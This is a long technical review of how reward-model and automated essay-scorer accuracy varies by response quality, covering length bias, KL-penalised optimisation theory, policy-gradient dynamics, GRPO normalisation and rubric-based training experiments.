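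Reward models may often have to choose between very similar responses. In another part of the study, 25 language models each answered 100 open-ended requests 50 times. The researchers measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where two randomly chosen answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. For a single model answering a single request, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river or a weaver. Answers with the same idea can still differ in quality, but a reward model has fewer differences to judge them by.

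### Safe and unsafe pairs

Meta's safety data allow a partial test of quality level and quality gap together. Annotators labelled each response safe or unsafe, so a pair could have two safe responses, two unsafe ones or one of each. The table shows the accuracy of Meta's safety model on each kind of pair.

| Pair | Share of safety data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One safe, one unsafe | 18% | 94.3% |
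| Both safe | 47% | 56.9% |
| Both unsafe | 35% | 59.9% |

Accuracy depended far more on whether the two responses differed in safety than on how safe they were. It was at least 34 points higher when only one response was safe than when both or neither were, but only three points lower for two safe responses than for two unsafe ones. That small difference suggests that reward models are worse at comparing good responses, though annotators may have found clearer differences between unsafe responses, which can range from mildly careless to dangerous.

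The 94.3% also somewhat overstates how often the reward model agrees with people. Touvron and colleagues excluded pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because they thought people should prefer the safer response. This removed disagreements from the mixed pairs but not from the other two groups. The exclusion probably doesn't explain all of the mixed pairs' advantage, which is large.

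Binary labels can't identify responses of middling quality, but Touvron and colleagues also had three people rate individual responses from 1 to 7. They found that their reward models' scores were well calibrated with these ratings overall. This suggests that the models capture broad differences in quality, but average scores can rise steadily from one rating to the next even if a reward model often puts two middling responses in the wrong order. With ratings like these, researchers could also select pairs with the same difference in rating from each quality band.

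## Length as a hidden source of agreement

Longer essays usually get higher marks, and longer chatbot responses win most comparisons. Many of the features that machines use to predict these judgements also rise with word count. Machine and human scores can therefore agree closely because both follow length, even if the machine's scores don't separate good essays from bad ones of the same length. If length is a better guide to quality in some quality bands than in others, that alone could make agreement vary with quality.

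### Holding length fixed

Suppose a human and a machine score six essays, two at each of three lengths.

| Length | Human scores | Machine scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 1 and 2 | 2 and 1 |
| 200 words | 3 and 4 | 4 and 3 |
| 300 words | 5 and 6 | 6 and 5 |

The correlation and the quadratic weighted kappa are both 0.83, which usually counts as strong agreement. Yet whenever two essays are the same length, the machine scores the worse one higher.

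Partial correlation measures how closely two sets of scores agree after removing whatever a third variable predicts about each of them. Let r_hm be the correlation between human and machine scores, r_hl the correlation between human scores and length, and r_ml the correlation between machine scores and length. Then

partial correlation = (r_hm − r_hl × r_ml) / √((1 − r_hl²)(1 − r_ml²))

In the example, both sets of scores correlate with length at 0.9562, so the partial correlation is (0.8286 − 0.9143)/(1 − 0.9143), or −1. In a less extreme case, where all three correlations are 0.80, the partial correlation is (0.80 − 0.64)/(1 − 0.64), or 0.44.

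If good writers write more because they have more to say, holding length fixed also removes real agreement about quality. A fall from 0.80 to 0.44 therefore doesn't mean that nearly half of the agreement was spurious. Partial correlation shows how much of the agreement length could account for, but we need other evidence to determine how much of that reflects quality.

### What essay scorers measure beyond length

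*Analytic Scoring of TOEFL® CBT Essays* (Lee, Gentile and Kantor, 2008) covers 930 essays, 465 on each of two questions. Each essay had an overall score from 1 to 6, averaged over two raters, and separate scores for six aspects of writing. The overall score correlated with word count at 0.89 on one question and 0.90 on the other. Its correlation with the score for development of ideas was 0.88 on both questions, but fell to 0.35 when the researchers controlled for word count and its square, which allows for a curved relationship. With the same controls, the correlation for grammar and usage fell less, from 0.83 to 0.47 on the first question and from 0.85 to 0.55 on the second.

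They then did the same with the features that e-rater version 2 measures. The table shows how some of these correlated with the overall human score.

| Feature | Correlation | With length held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the vocabulary of top-scoring essays | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| Number of introductory, main and supporting points, compared with an ideal | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Vocabulary level, from how common the words are | 0.60 | 0.07 |
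| Accuracy of spelling and punctuation | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Average length of each of those points | 0.26 | −0.14 |
| Average word length | 0.13 | 0.38 |

Most of the features that looked strongest lost most of their correlation after controlling for essay length. Average word length then became the best feature, but it adds only about 3 percentage points to the variance explained, because essay length already accounts for about 80%. Several such features together could add more.

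These correlations with length are unusually high. Part of the sample had 50 essays at every score from 2 to 6, so the scores were more spread out than in a normal exam sitting, and a wider spread raises correlations. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) cites a review in which most studies found correlations of 0.50 to 0.70 between length and quality.

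The developers of e-rater knew about the problem early. *Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers* (Burstein and Chodorow) explains that they left direct measures of length out of the system because the scoring guide doesn't mention length. But early versions counted features such as subordinate clauses, and a longer essay has more of these whether or not it is better written. *Beyond Essay Length* (Chodorow and Burstein, 2004) found that one early version, e-rater99, explained little of the variation in human TOEFL scores beyond what length alone could predict. A later version, e-rater01, did significantly better because it relied more on topical content and on the complexity and diversity of vocabulary.

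Attali and Burstein acknowledged, when describing version 2, that a program that considered only length could agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with each other, but would not be valid. They therefore divided the number of errors by the number of words, which removed most of the effect of length. Some of the effect remained because they added one to each error count before dividing, to avoid zeros. An error-free essay of 400 words therefore has an error rate of 0.0025 and looks more accurate than an error-free essay of 100 words, which has a rate of 0.01.

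The two features with the largest weights, organisation and development, also still depended on length. Organisation compares the essay with a five-paragraph model that has an introduction, three main points with support, and a conclusion. Development is the average length of these parts. Multiplying the number of parts by their average length gives roughly the essay's length, so a scorer that rewards both features will usually reward longer essays.

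### Whether length is a legitimate sign of quality

Les Perelman, in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, argues that automated scoring is little more than counting. He points out that two ETS researchers, Attali and Powers, found organisation and development so closely correlated with word count that they could use word count instead. NCTE's *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 position statement by English teachers in the United States, similarly objects to systems that judge development by the length and number of sentences in each paragraph.

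Perelman also blames the exams for the link between length and scores. He collected results from several sources, including his own tests at MIT, and found that length accounted for 40% to 60% of the variance in scores when students had 25 minutes to write, about 20% when they had an hour, and 10% or less when they had 72 hours. He thinks length matters so much in short exams because students have to write about something they may never have considered, with no set length.

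These tasks differ in more than the time allowed. Assignments with longer deadlines often specify a length, so the essays vary less in length. This range restriction probably explains some of the drop. Perelman's lowest figure, 1.7%, comes from untimed psychology essays with a limit of 1,250 words. His results therefore don't show that length is irrelevant whenever writers have enough time.

Testing researchers reply that developing an argument takes a certain number of words, and that raters are right to reward essays that develop one. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite College Board research that makes this case for the essay section of the SAT, a US college admission test, where word count explained 39% of the variance in scores. The case is stronger for a foreign-language exam, where writing 400 words in half an hour is itself a sign of fluency.

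Fleckenstein and colleagues tested how far length reflects ability, using 2,389 essays that secondary-school students in Germany and Switzerland wrote in response to one TOEFL question. They measured English proficiency by combining school grades, reading and listening tests, and the students' own ratings of their writing. Proficiency and a few background variables together explained 38% of the variance in expert scores, and adding word count raised this to 62%.

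The extra 24 percentage points could mean the experts overvalued length. But the measure of proficiency included no independent test of writing, so some of the extra variance could come from writing skills that grades and reading tests miss. Fleckenstein and colleagues think both explanations are partly right.

They also ran an experiment in which 84 trainee teachers scored essays from the same collection, with equal numbers of short, medium and long essays at each level of expert score. The trainees gave the short essays an average of 3.11 and the long ones 2.70, so among essays that experts had rated equally, they preferred the shorter ones. The experts may have been too generous to long essays, or the trainees may have penalised long essays for having more mistakes. If experts do favour length, training may not remove that preference. Two studies that Fleckenstein and colleagues cite compared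 experienced and novice raters, and in both the experienced raters' scores followed length slightly more closely.

Machine scorers can also amplify the human preference for longer essays. According to another study they cite, standard e-rater models gave length more weight than human raters did on essays from a US national writing assessment. Even people who accept length as a fair sign of quality have reason to object to that, especially if students learn to pad their essays.

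### Length in reward models

Reward models learn from people who often choose the longer response. On the Chatbot Arena pairs that Frick and colleagues collected, always choosing the longer response beat guessing by nearly 60% as much as the best reward model did. That doesn't prove the reward model uses length, because longer responses may often be more helpful.

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues found that reward models tended to favour long responses, so they tried subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for each unit of length. A 2024 method called ODIN instead gave the reward model two outputs, one for length and one for quality, and kept only the quality output after training. Both approaches treat the effect of length as linear.

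Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained reward models on 30,000 of Anthropic's comparisons, then trained a small second model to predict the reward from length alone. Reward rose steeply with length among short responses, levelled off among longer ones, and in some cases fell slightly for the longest. They then retrained the reward model to predict human choices while keeping its scores as unrelated as possible to the small model's predictions. Training switched between the two models every eight steps.

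The correction slightly lowered overall accuracy. It made the reward model less accurate when people had chosen the longer response and more accurate when they had chosen the shorter one. People had chosen the longer response in 58% of the test pairs, so a model that uses length as a shortcut has an advantage in overall accuracy. The made-up figures below illustrate this.

| Reward model | Longer response chosen | Shorter response chosen | Overall | Average of the two groups |
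|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 80% | 50% | 67.4% | 65% |
| After correction | 72% | 60% | 67.0% | 66% |
| Longer response always preferred | 100% | 0% | 58.0% | 50% |

Giving the two groups equal weight removes the length-only rule's advantage, but it doesn't show whether people had good reason to choose the longer response.

People often prefer longer responses, for example when a prompt asks for a detailed explanation. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues that tested two corrections for length bias: balancing the training data by length, and using two outputs to separate length from quality. Both lowered accuracy on human preferences and more than doubled the number of failures on prompts where length mattered. Bu and colleagues' own method adjusts the weight of length to suit the prompt.

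A correction can also change the reward in unexpected ways. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests corrections that use a probe, a simple model that finds a feature such as length in the reward model's internal activity. It reports that, in one reward model already trained to have no length bias, the rank correlation between length and reward rose from 0.369 to 0.441 after the correction. The researchers say the probe slightly reduced an earlier overcorrection, so the rise isn't necessarily a failure. But a correlation alone can't show how strongly a good reward model should favour longer responses.

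Length is also hard to separate from formatting. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold passages as separate biases, but longer responses usually have room for more of all three. A reward model that no longer favours length directly may still favour longer responses because of these features.

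Lamparth and colleagues argue that training can move from one such feature to another. They tested this by training a small language model with a length penalty, which subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward model's score for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). The responses became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed.

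The penalty clearly caused the change, but perhaps only by making answers shorter, rather than by shifting the policy towards a different bias. A short answer leaves less room for expressing doubts or working through a problem, so the model could sound surer and be wrong more often.

They also proved, more generally, that no score calculated on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a correction that works from one that replaces length with another bias or one that overcorrects. This holds even if the researchers know the true quality of every test response, because the policy may produce different kinds of responses once training starts. They found that none of 30 published works on correcting biases reported enough evidence to show that its correction worked. The small drop in accuracy that Zhao and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence about how well a corrected reward model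 would work in training.

### Where in the quality range length helps most

Length might separate bad responses from adequate ones better than it separates adequate ones from good ones. A 50-word answer may be too short to cover the subject, while a 600-word answer may be no better than a 400-word one. If so, removing the effect of length would lower agreement most at the bottom of the range.

Some scoring rules explicitly tie scores to length. In the TOEFL study, Lee and colleagues told the raters who scored separate aspects of writing to give essays of less than about 90 words the lowest score on every aspect.

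The essays Fleckenstein and colleagues used provide a test further up the scale. They chose essays to which two experts had given the same score, removed those of extreme length, and divided the rest into three nearly equal groups by word count.

| Expert score | Up to 261 words | 262–318 words | 319 words or more | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 17% | 8% | 195 |
| 3 | 34% | 39% | 27% | 763 |
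| 4 | 6% | 31% | 62% | 350 |

Suppose we guess that the better of two essays is the one in the longer group, and toss a coin if both are in the same group. These figures imply that we would be right 71% of the time when the essays scored 2 and 3, and 72% of the time when they scored 3 and 4. The difference between these rates has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so length was about equally useful on both sides of the middle score.

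This is evidence against a large difference between low-scoring and high-scoring essays, but only over part of the scale. The selection left out scores of 0, 1 and 5, so we can't tell whether length is more useful for identifying the worst essays. Removing the shortest essays may have made length look less useful for this than it is. Essays on which two experts agreed are also probably easier to tell apart than others.

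The same table shows how length could make agreement appear to dip in the middle of the score range. A machine that gave 2 to every essay in the shortest group, 3 to the middle group and 4 to the longest would match the experts on 75% of the essays they scored 2, 39% of those they scored 3 and 62% of those they scored 4. Much of this dip comes from dividing the essays into equal thirds when the experts gave 58% of them a 3.

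Among essays that experts had scored 2, the trainee teachers gave the short ones an average of 2.33 and the long ones 1.49. At the other two score levels, the averages for short and long essays differed by only about 0.2. People may therefore disagree most about the value of length when the writing is weak, which is also where a scorer that rewards length would differ most from these trainees. But each combination of score and length had only five essays, so one or two unusual essays could have affected the result.

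The curve that Zhao and colleagues found suggests that length affects reward models' scores most when responses are short. If bad responses are mostly short, length would help the model most at the bottom of the quality range. But length doesn't always indicate quality, and Zhao and colleagues didn't sort their responses by human-rated quality.

When the effect of length is curved, a straight-line correction can also reduce the bias at some lengths and increase it at others. Suppose three responses are equally good, but a reward model scores the 200-word one 1 point above the 100-word one, and the 400-word one 0.2 points above the 200-word one. Subtracting 0.3 points per 100 words leaves the 200-word response 0.7 points ahead of the 100-word one, but puts the 400-word response 0.4 points behind the 200-word one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the longer response would then have a 67% chance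 of being preferred in the first pair and a 40% chance in the second, when both should be 50%. If quality rises with length, the correction would leave too much reward for length in the low-quality band and too little in the high-quality band.

Length may also make some responses harder to judge. The NCTE statement claims that machine scoring gets worse as essays get longer. Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, sees inconclusive signs in the Hewlett competition that people scored the longer essays more reliably than machines did. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on long responses, finds that accuracy is strongly related to response length for reward models that write out a judgement, but not for those that only output a score. If good responses tend to be longer, these effects of length could make results differ between quality bands even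 if quality itself had no effect.

No published analysis appears to compare machine-human agreement in low, middle and high quality bands before and after removing the effect of length, for either essays or reward models. For reward models, researchers could take pairs with the same human-rated gap from each band, include equal numbers in which the better response is longer and shorter, and measure how correcting for length changes accuracy in each group. For essays, they could compare neighbouring scores among essays of similar length. This would take a large collection, because some combinations of length and score are rare. Of Fleckenstein and colleagues' 1,308 essays, only 22 were short and scored 4, and only 15 were long and scored 2.

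## Theory of which responses training pushes on

The mathematics mostly indicates that middling responses do not receive most of the training pressure, even when they make up most of what a policy writes. It also shows how they can slow training.

"Middling" can mean average on a fixed scale or typical of what the policy currently writes, and what is typical changes during training. Suppose people would rate most of a weak policy's answers 2 or 3 out of 10. Training then makes an answer rated 5 more likely, because it is among the policy's best. Once most answers would be rated 7, training makes that same answer less likely, because it is now among the worst.

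### The end point under a KL penalty

Let β be the strength of the KL penalty, which Liu and colleagues call τ. Let π₀(y) be the starting probability of response y, π(y) its probability after training and r(y) its reward. Adding a little probability to y changes the objective, the average reward minus the penalty, at the rate

r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β

At the best possible policy, this rate must be the same for every response. Otherwise, moving probability from a response with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would improve the objective. So log(π(y)/π₀(y)) equals r(y)/β plus a constant, which gives

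π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.5, the better one ends up 2.7 times as likely when β is 0.5 and 148 times as likely when β is 0.1. A smaller β means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little without the spread of the rewards.

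Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, calls this reweighting "exponential tilting" and argues that it can amplify errors when the learned reward differs from true quality. The amount of amplification depends on where the errors occur.

Suppose the starting policy's responses to a prompt have rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1, so each third of the range starts with a third of the probability. The table shows where the probability ends up. It also shows how much the average true reward falls if the reward model puts every response in the correct third but scrambles the order within one third.

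| Third | Final probability, β = 0.5 | Final probability, β = 0.1 | Loss if scrambled, β = 0.5 | Loss if scrambled, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 15% | 0.1% | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| Middle | 29% | 3.4% | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| Top | 56% | 96.4% | 0.010 | 0.076 |

At β = 0.5, the middle third's share changes least, falling by about 4 percentage points while the bottom third loses 18 and the top third gains 23. At β = 0.1, the middle third loses nearly all its probability, so the order of responses within it hardly matters. Scrambling the order within the top third does exp(1/(3β)) times as much harm as scrambling it within the middle third, which is about 2 times at β = 0.5 and 28 times at β = 0.1. With best-of-n selection from 16 samples, the chosen response comes from the top third 99.8% of the time.

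The average reward rises from 0.50 at the start to 0.66 at β = 0.5 and 0.90 at β = 0.1. A response with a reward of 0.65 is above the starting average but well below the average at β = 0.1. It ends up 15% more likely than at the start when β is 0.5, but 70% less likely when β is 0.1.

This pattern doesn't depend on rewards being evenly spread. If rewards follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation, the middle third gets 28% of the probability at β = 0.5 and 0.7% at β = 0.1. The assumption that middling responses take most of the pressure is closer to correct when nearly everything the policy writes is middling. Suppose 90% of responses have a reward of 0.5, 5% have a reward of 0 and 5% have a reward of 1. At β = 0.5, 85% of the trained policy's responses are still middling, so differences in quality among them would matter a good deal, but at β = 0.1 only 11% are middling.

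### Why errors at the top dominate

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, prove a general version of this result. They assume that true rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 among the starting policy's responses to each prompt. This holds if the reward is a percentile rank, in which case a policy's average reward is also its win rate against the starting policy. The reward model may put the responses in the wrong order, but its scores must have the same even spread. The theorem then has two parts. First, the trained policy's KL divergence from the starting policy depends only on β, whatever errors the reward model makes. Second, the trained policy's average true reward is

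∫₀¹ q(u) exp(u/β) du / (β(exp(1/β) − 1))

where q(u) is the true reward of the response that the reward model scores u. A perfect reward model has q(u) = u. The exponential term gives errors at high scores far more weight. At β = 0.1, an error at a score of 0.95 counts 90 times as much as an equally large error at 0.50.

The next table uses this formula to compare four reward models. The starting policy's average true reward is 0.50.

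| Reward model | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Middle third in reverse order | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Top third in reverse order | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| All but the top tenth in reverse order | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.97 |

When a reward model ranks the top third of responses in reverse order, true reward rises and then falls as optimisation gets stronger. In Zhang and colleagues' own curves, errors at the top likewise do little harm at first but become disastrous as optimisation continues, while a model that ranks only the top 10% correctly soon approaches the best possible result. They concluded that accuracy among high-quality responses is enough to guide training, and then tested this with language models.

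That conclusion holds only under strong optimisation. At β = 0.5, training with the reward model that ranks only the top tenth of responses correctly makes the policy worse than it was before. A developer who optimises gently, perhaps because they distrust the reward model, still needs it to rank responses roughly correctly across the whole range of quality.

The exponential weight also depends on the score a response receives, not on its true quality, so a middling response that the reward model scores as excellent counts as an error at the top. Suppose the model swaps the scores of 1% of the middle third with those of 1% of the top third. At β = 0.1, this lowers the average true reward by 0.0031, slightly more than scrambling the entire middle third. Swapping all of both thirds would lower it by 0.31. Errors in scoring middling responses can therefore do serious damage, but mainly when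 they place some of those responses above better ones in the top third.

The theorem assumes that the score depends only on quality, so two equally good responses get the same score. A reward model that favours length breaks this assumption. The formula still works if q(u) is redefined as the average true quality of all the responses scored u. If many padded, mediocre responses shared a high score, q(u) would then be low where the weight is greatest.

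"Top" here means the top of the range of responses the starting policy writes for a given prompt. For a weak policy, that may be an answer people would rate 5 out of 10. The theorem then implies that the reward model must judge answers rated around 5 accurately. The theorem places no special importance on accuracy for answers rated 9, which the policy almost never writes.

### The push at each step

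The exponential formula describes where training ends if it runs to completion. In practice, developers take a limited number of small steps, each based on a sample of responses, and the path training takes can matter as much as its endpoint.

In the simplest model of a policy, each response has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that number. Policy gradient methods change the logits in the direction that raises average reward fastest. Each response's logit then changes at the rate

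probability of the response × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

The part in brackets is the response's advantage. A typical response has an advantage near zero, so training barely pushes on it, however common it is. If rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the middle third of responses receives 11% of the total push, counting both upward and downward pushes, and each outer third receives 44%. In the example where 90% of responses have a reward of 0.5, those responses receive no push because 0.5 is also the average.

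A response that is mediocre on a fixed scale can still be much better than the policy's average, in which case training may push it more strongly than any other response. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with five possible responses. The figures below are for the case where the best response starts at 5%.

| Response | Reward | Starting probability | Advantage | Push |
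|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 5% | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Mediocre | 0.8 | 50% | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Each of three bad ones | −1 | 15% | −1.0 | −0.15 |

The best response has the largest advantage, but the mediocre response is ten times as likely, so its logit grows eight times as fast. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the best response at first becomes less likely, falling from 5% to well under 1% while the policy comes to produce the mediocre response almost every time.

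Escape is slow because training pushes on the best response in proportion to its advantage times its probability. The average reward is now close to 0.8, so the advantage is only about 0.2, and the probability is tiny. If p is the probability of the best response and the mediocre one has the rest, p grows at the rate 0.4p²(1 − p)². Growth is about 80 times slower at p = 1% than at p = 10%.

Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1. The average reward starts at −0.9, and the best response is the only one with a positive advantage. Its probability rises from the first step, so the policy learns to write the best response sooner than it would with the correct reward.

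### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long. Their theorem covers one best response, one mediocre response with a reward above the starting average, and any number of equally bad ones. They compare training on the true reward with training on a reward that differs only in scoring the mediocre response as badly as the bad ones. For any length of time, training on the true reward takes at least that much longer if the best response starts out unlikely enough.

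If the best response starts with probability p, training on the true reward takes at least a constant times p^(−14/13), while training on the altered reward takes at most a constant times p^(−1). Because the exponents are close, the ratio between these bounds grows by a factor of only 1.7 for every thousandfold fall in p. The real delay can be much longer than the bound, but "arbitrarily long" does not by itself imply a large difference at realistic probabilities.

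From this and related results, they sort errors by their effect on training.

| Error | Effect |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores above the best one | Harmful: the policy may learn to write the bad response |
| A likely bad response scores above the average but below the best | Harmful: training can stall on it |
| A wrong score is below the policy's starting average | Usually benign: the response loses probability anyway |
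| A response the policy almost never writes gets a wrong score | Benign: the response has too little probability to affect training |
| A mediocre response, likelier than the best one, scores too low | Can be beneficial: the policy doesn't stall on it |

Pairwise accuracy counts all ranking errors equally. It penalises a reward model for ranking a mediocre response below a bad one, even if both score so low that the policy would soon stop producing either. But giving the best response a low score is harmful, because the policy then learns to avoid it.

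The guarantee for rare responses is also limited to extremely rare responses or very short training. In the simple model, the starting probability below which an error is provably harmless shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 for each unit of training time, or ten steps at the learning rate in the researchers' example. Errors on rare responses may remain harmless for longer than the proof guarantees.

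The theorem also assumes that raising one response's logit leaves the others unchanged, but in a language model, learning to write one response usually changes the probability of similar ones. Shang and colleagues show that the delay gets longer if the features of the best and mediocre responses point in opposing directions, and the policy may then never reach the best response. If the features overlap, the mediocre response need not cause a delay, and when they are extremely similar, rewarding it may even be necessary for reaching the best one. A decent essay and an excellent one on the same question probably have much in common, which would make a stall less likely than the theorem suggests, but a safe, evasive answer and a bold, correct one may have less in common.

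Their analysis uses one prompt, exact gradients and no KL penalty. However, the five-response example behaves similarly with sampled gradients, and they also found stalls in language models. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, found a clear case when they trained a small language model to speed up C++ programs. The reward was 0 for an incorrect program and the speed-up for a correct one, so the reward for copying the input was 1. Before training, 74.4% of the model's programs were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster than the input, and 2.1% were correct and faster.

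Under two standard methods, the model soon learned to copy the input. More than 98% of its programs were then correct, and the average reward settled just below 1. Copying had correctly received a mediocre reward, so the stall was not caused by a scoring error. The researchers' method gives more weight to reward levels that the policy reaches less often. With the same amount of training, it reached an average reward of 2.92.

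### Why the two theorems disagree

Zhang and colleagues find that errors in scoring the best responses matter most, while Shang and colleagues find that training can depend on the score of a mediocre response. Applying the exponential formula to the five-response example shows how both findings can be true.

| | Start | End, β = 0.5 | End, β = 0.1 | End, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 13% | 42% | 85% |
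| Mediocre | 50% | 85% | 58% | 15% |
| Bad | 45% | 2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The best response is more likely at every one of these end points than at the start. Its probability falls temporarily during policy gradient training, so a theorem about the end point can't capture the fall.

The theorems also rest on different assumptions about how common good responses are. Zhang and colleagues assume that a tenth of the starting policy's responses are in the top tenth for quality, so training always has good responses to reinforce. The delay in Shang and colleagues' theorem appears when the best response is rare and a single mediocre one is common.

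The effect of an error on a rare response also depends on how long training runs. At β = 0.1, a response with a one-in-a-million starting probability and a score mistakenly set 1.5 points above all the others would end up with about 77% of the probability. In a short run, the policy would almost certainly never write that response, so the error would have no effect.

Finally, Zhang and colleagues' theorem requires the reward model's scores to have the same distribution as the true rewards, which excludes the beneficial error. With that error, the trained policy writes the best response almost every time at β = 0.1, and its average true reward is 1.00 instead of 0.88. But its KL divergence from the starting policy is three times as large. Training on the true reward gives the highest average true reward possible at a given divergence, so in this comparison the error helps by letting the policy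 move further from where it started.

### Dividing by the spread within a group

Many developers now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the policy writes several responses to each prompt. To get each response's advantage, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from that response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and so do rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two responses per prompt, the advantages depend only on which one scored higher.

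Ramasubramanian and colleagues note that this division leaves the relative weight of reward levels within a prompt unchanged. It gives more weight to prompts whose responses score nearly the same, so it magnifies small quality gaps at every quality level. Middling responses are affected only if their scores are close together.

Small differences in reward are also the most likely to be noise. Suppose the reward model's random errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the true quality of a group's responses has a standard deviation of 0.3, real differences account for 90% of the variance in their scores. If it is 0.03, they account for only 8%. The second group's advantages would be about a third as large as the first's, but dividing by each group's standard deviation makes them equally large. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result, that the lower limit on the noise in a prompt's update,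 measured as squared error, is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards.

*Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same problem in image generation, where nearly identical scores become large "illusory" advantages and the policy learns to exploit meaningless differences. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), the reward for a recommendation is the share of people who named the item, but an item named by one person in 40 can get the same advantage as an item named by all 40. The researchers call this 40-fold amplification a worst case. One training run without a control on length diverged, but another with that control trained normally.

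*PAPO* (2026) reports that when responses are scored only as right or wrong, all the advantages in a group are zero if every response is right or every one is wrong. In one model, the share of samples with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% during training. A reward model with continuous scores rarely produces exact ties, so GRPO turns slight differences in its scores into full-sized advantages.

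For right-or-wrong rewards, let p be the share of correct responses in a group. The analysis in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) implies that, other things being equal, the size of the update is proportional to √(p(1 − p)) when training divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and to p(1 − p) when it doesn't. Both are largest when half the responses are correct. A group with one correct response in eight gets 66% of that maximum with the division and 44% without it. Training therefore concentrates on prompts of middling difficulty for the current policy, not on responses of middling quality.

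Removing the division can help when rewards are continuous and noisy. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) compares GRPO with and without it, using a reward model trained on comparisons. Removing it raised the trained model's length-adjusted win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions. On creative writing prompts from another test, the win rate rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, though the margins of error slightly overlap. The division made little difference on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards.

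## Training experiments: whether accuracy in a given band improves the trained model

Several teams have trained language models on different rewards and compared the results. Their experiments give limited support to the idea that accuracy on the best responses matters most, because they usually changed accuracy across the whole range of response quality. None made a reward model less accurate only on middling responses.

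### Rubrics that separate great responses

After their theorem about errors at the top of the range, Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment on language models. They used rubrics instead of a trained reward model, each a list of yes-or-no criteria for a single prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria and gave each a weight from 1 to 3. During training, GPT-4.1-mini checked each response against the list, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria the response met.

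GPT-4.1 first wrote a rubric from the prompt alone. The researchers then showed it two responses and asked it to revise the rubric to tell them apart. For a prompt about a girl with symptoms of a blood clot behind the eyes, two responses with the right diagnosis each scored 18 out of 20 on the first rubric. The revised rubric added criteria about urgent scans and other affected nerves, and the responses scored 25 and 22 out of 27 on it.

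Some pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which the researchers call a good model, and others from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they call a great one. For two versions of the rubric, GPT-4.1 made four rounds of revisions, each based on the two responses that scored highest so far. One of these versions used responses from 16 leading models.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on each kind of rubric. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained policy's responses with those of Qwen3-8B, a finished model built from the same base. To measure accuracy by region, the researchers checked how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. Both responses in a pair came from Qwen3-8B in the high region and from the untrained policy in the low region.

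| Rubric revised on | High-region accuracy | Low-region accuracy | Win rate: general | Win rate: health | Win rate: finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (prompt only) | 40.3% | 66.2% | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

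Before training, the policy won only 5% of general, 11% of health and 6% of finance comparisons.

An accuracy below 50% isn't worse than guessing here, because the researchers counted ties as errors and yes-or-no criteria easily produce ties. Fewer ties could explain the whole gain in the high region. Suppose the first rubric tied on 30% of pairs and the one revised on four great pairs tied on 15%. Both would then have ranked 58% of their untied pairs correctly. Breaking ties is still useful, because training can't favour either response when their rewards are equal, but it differs from correcting wrong rankings.

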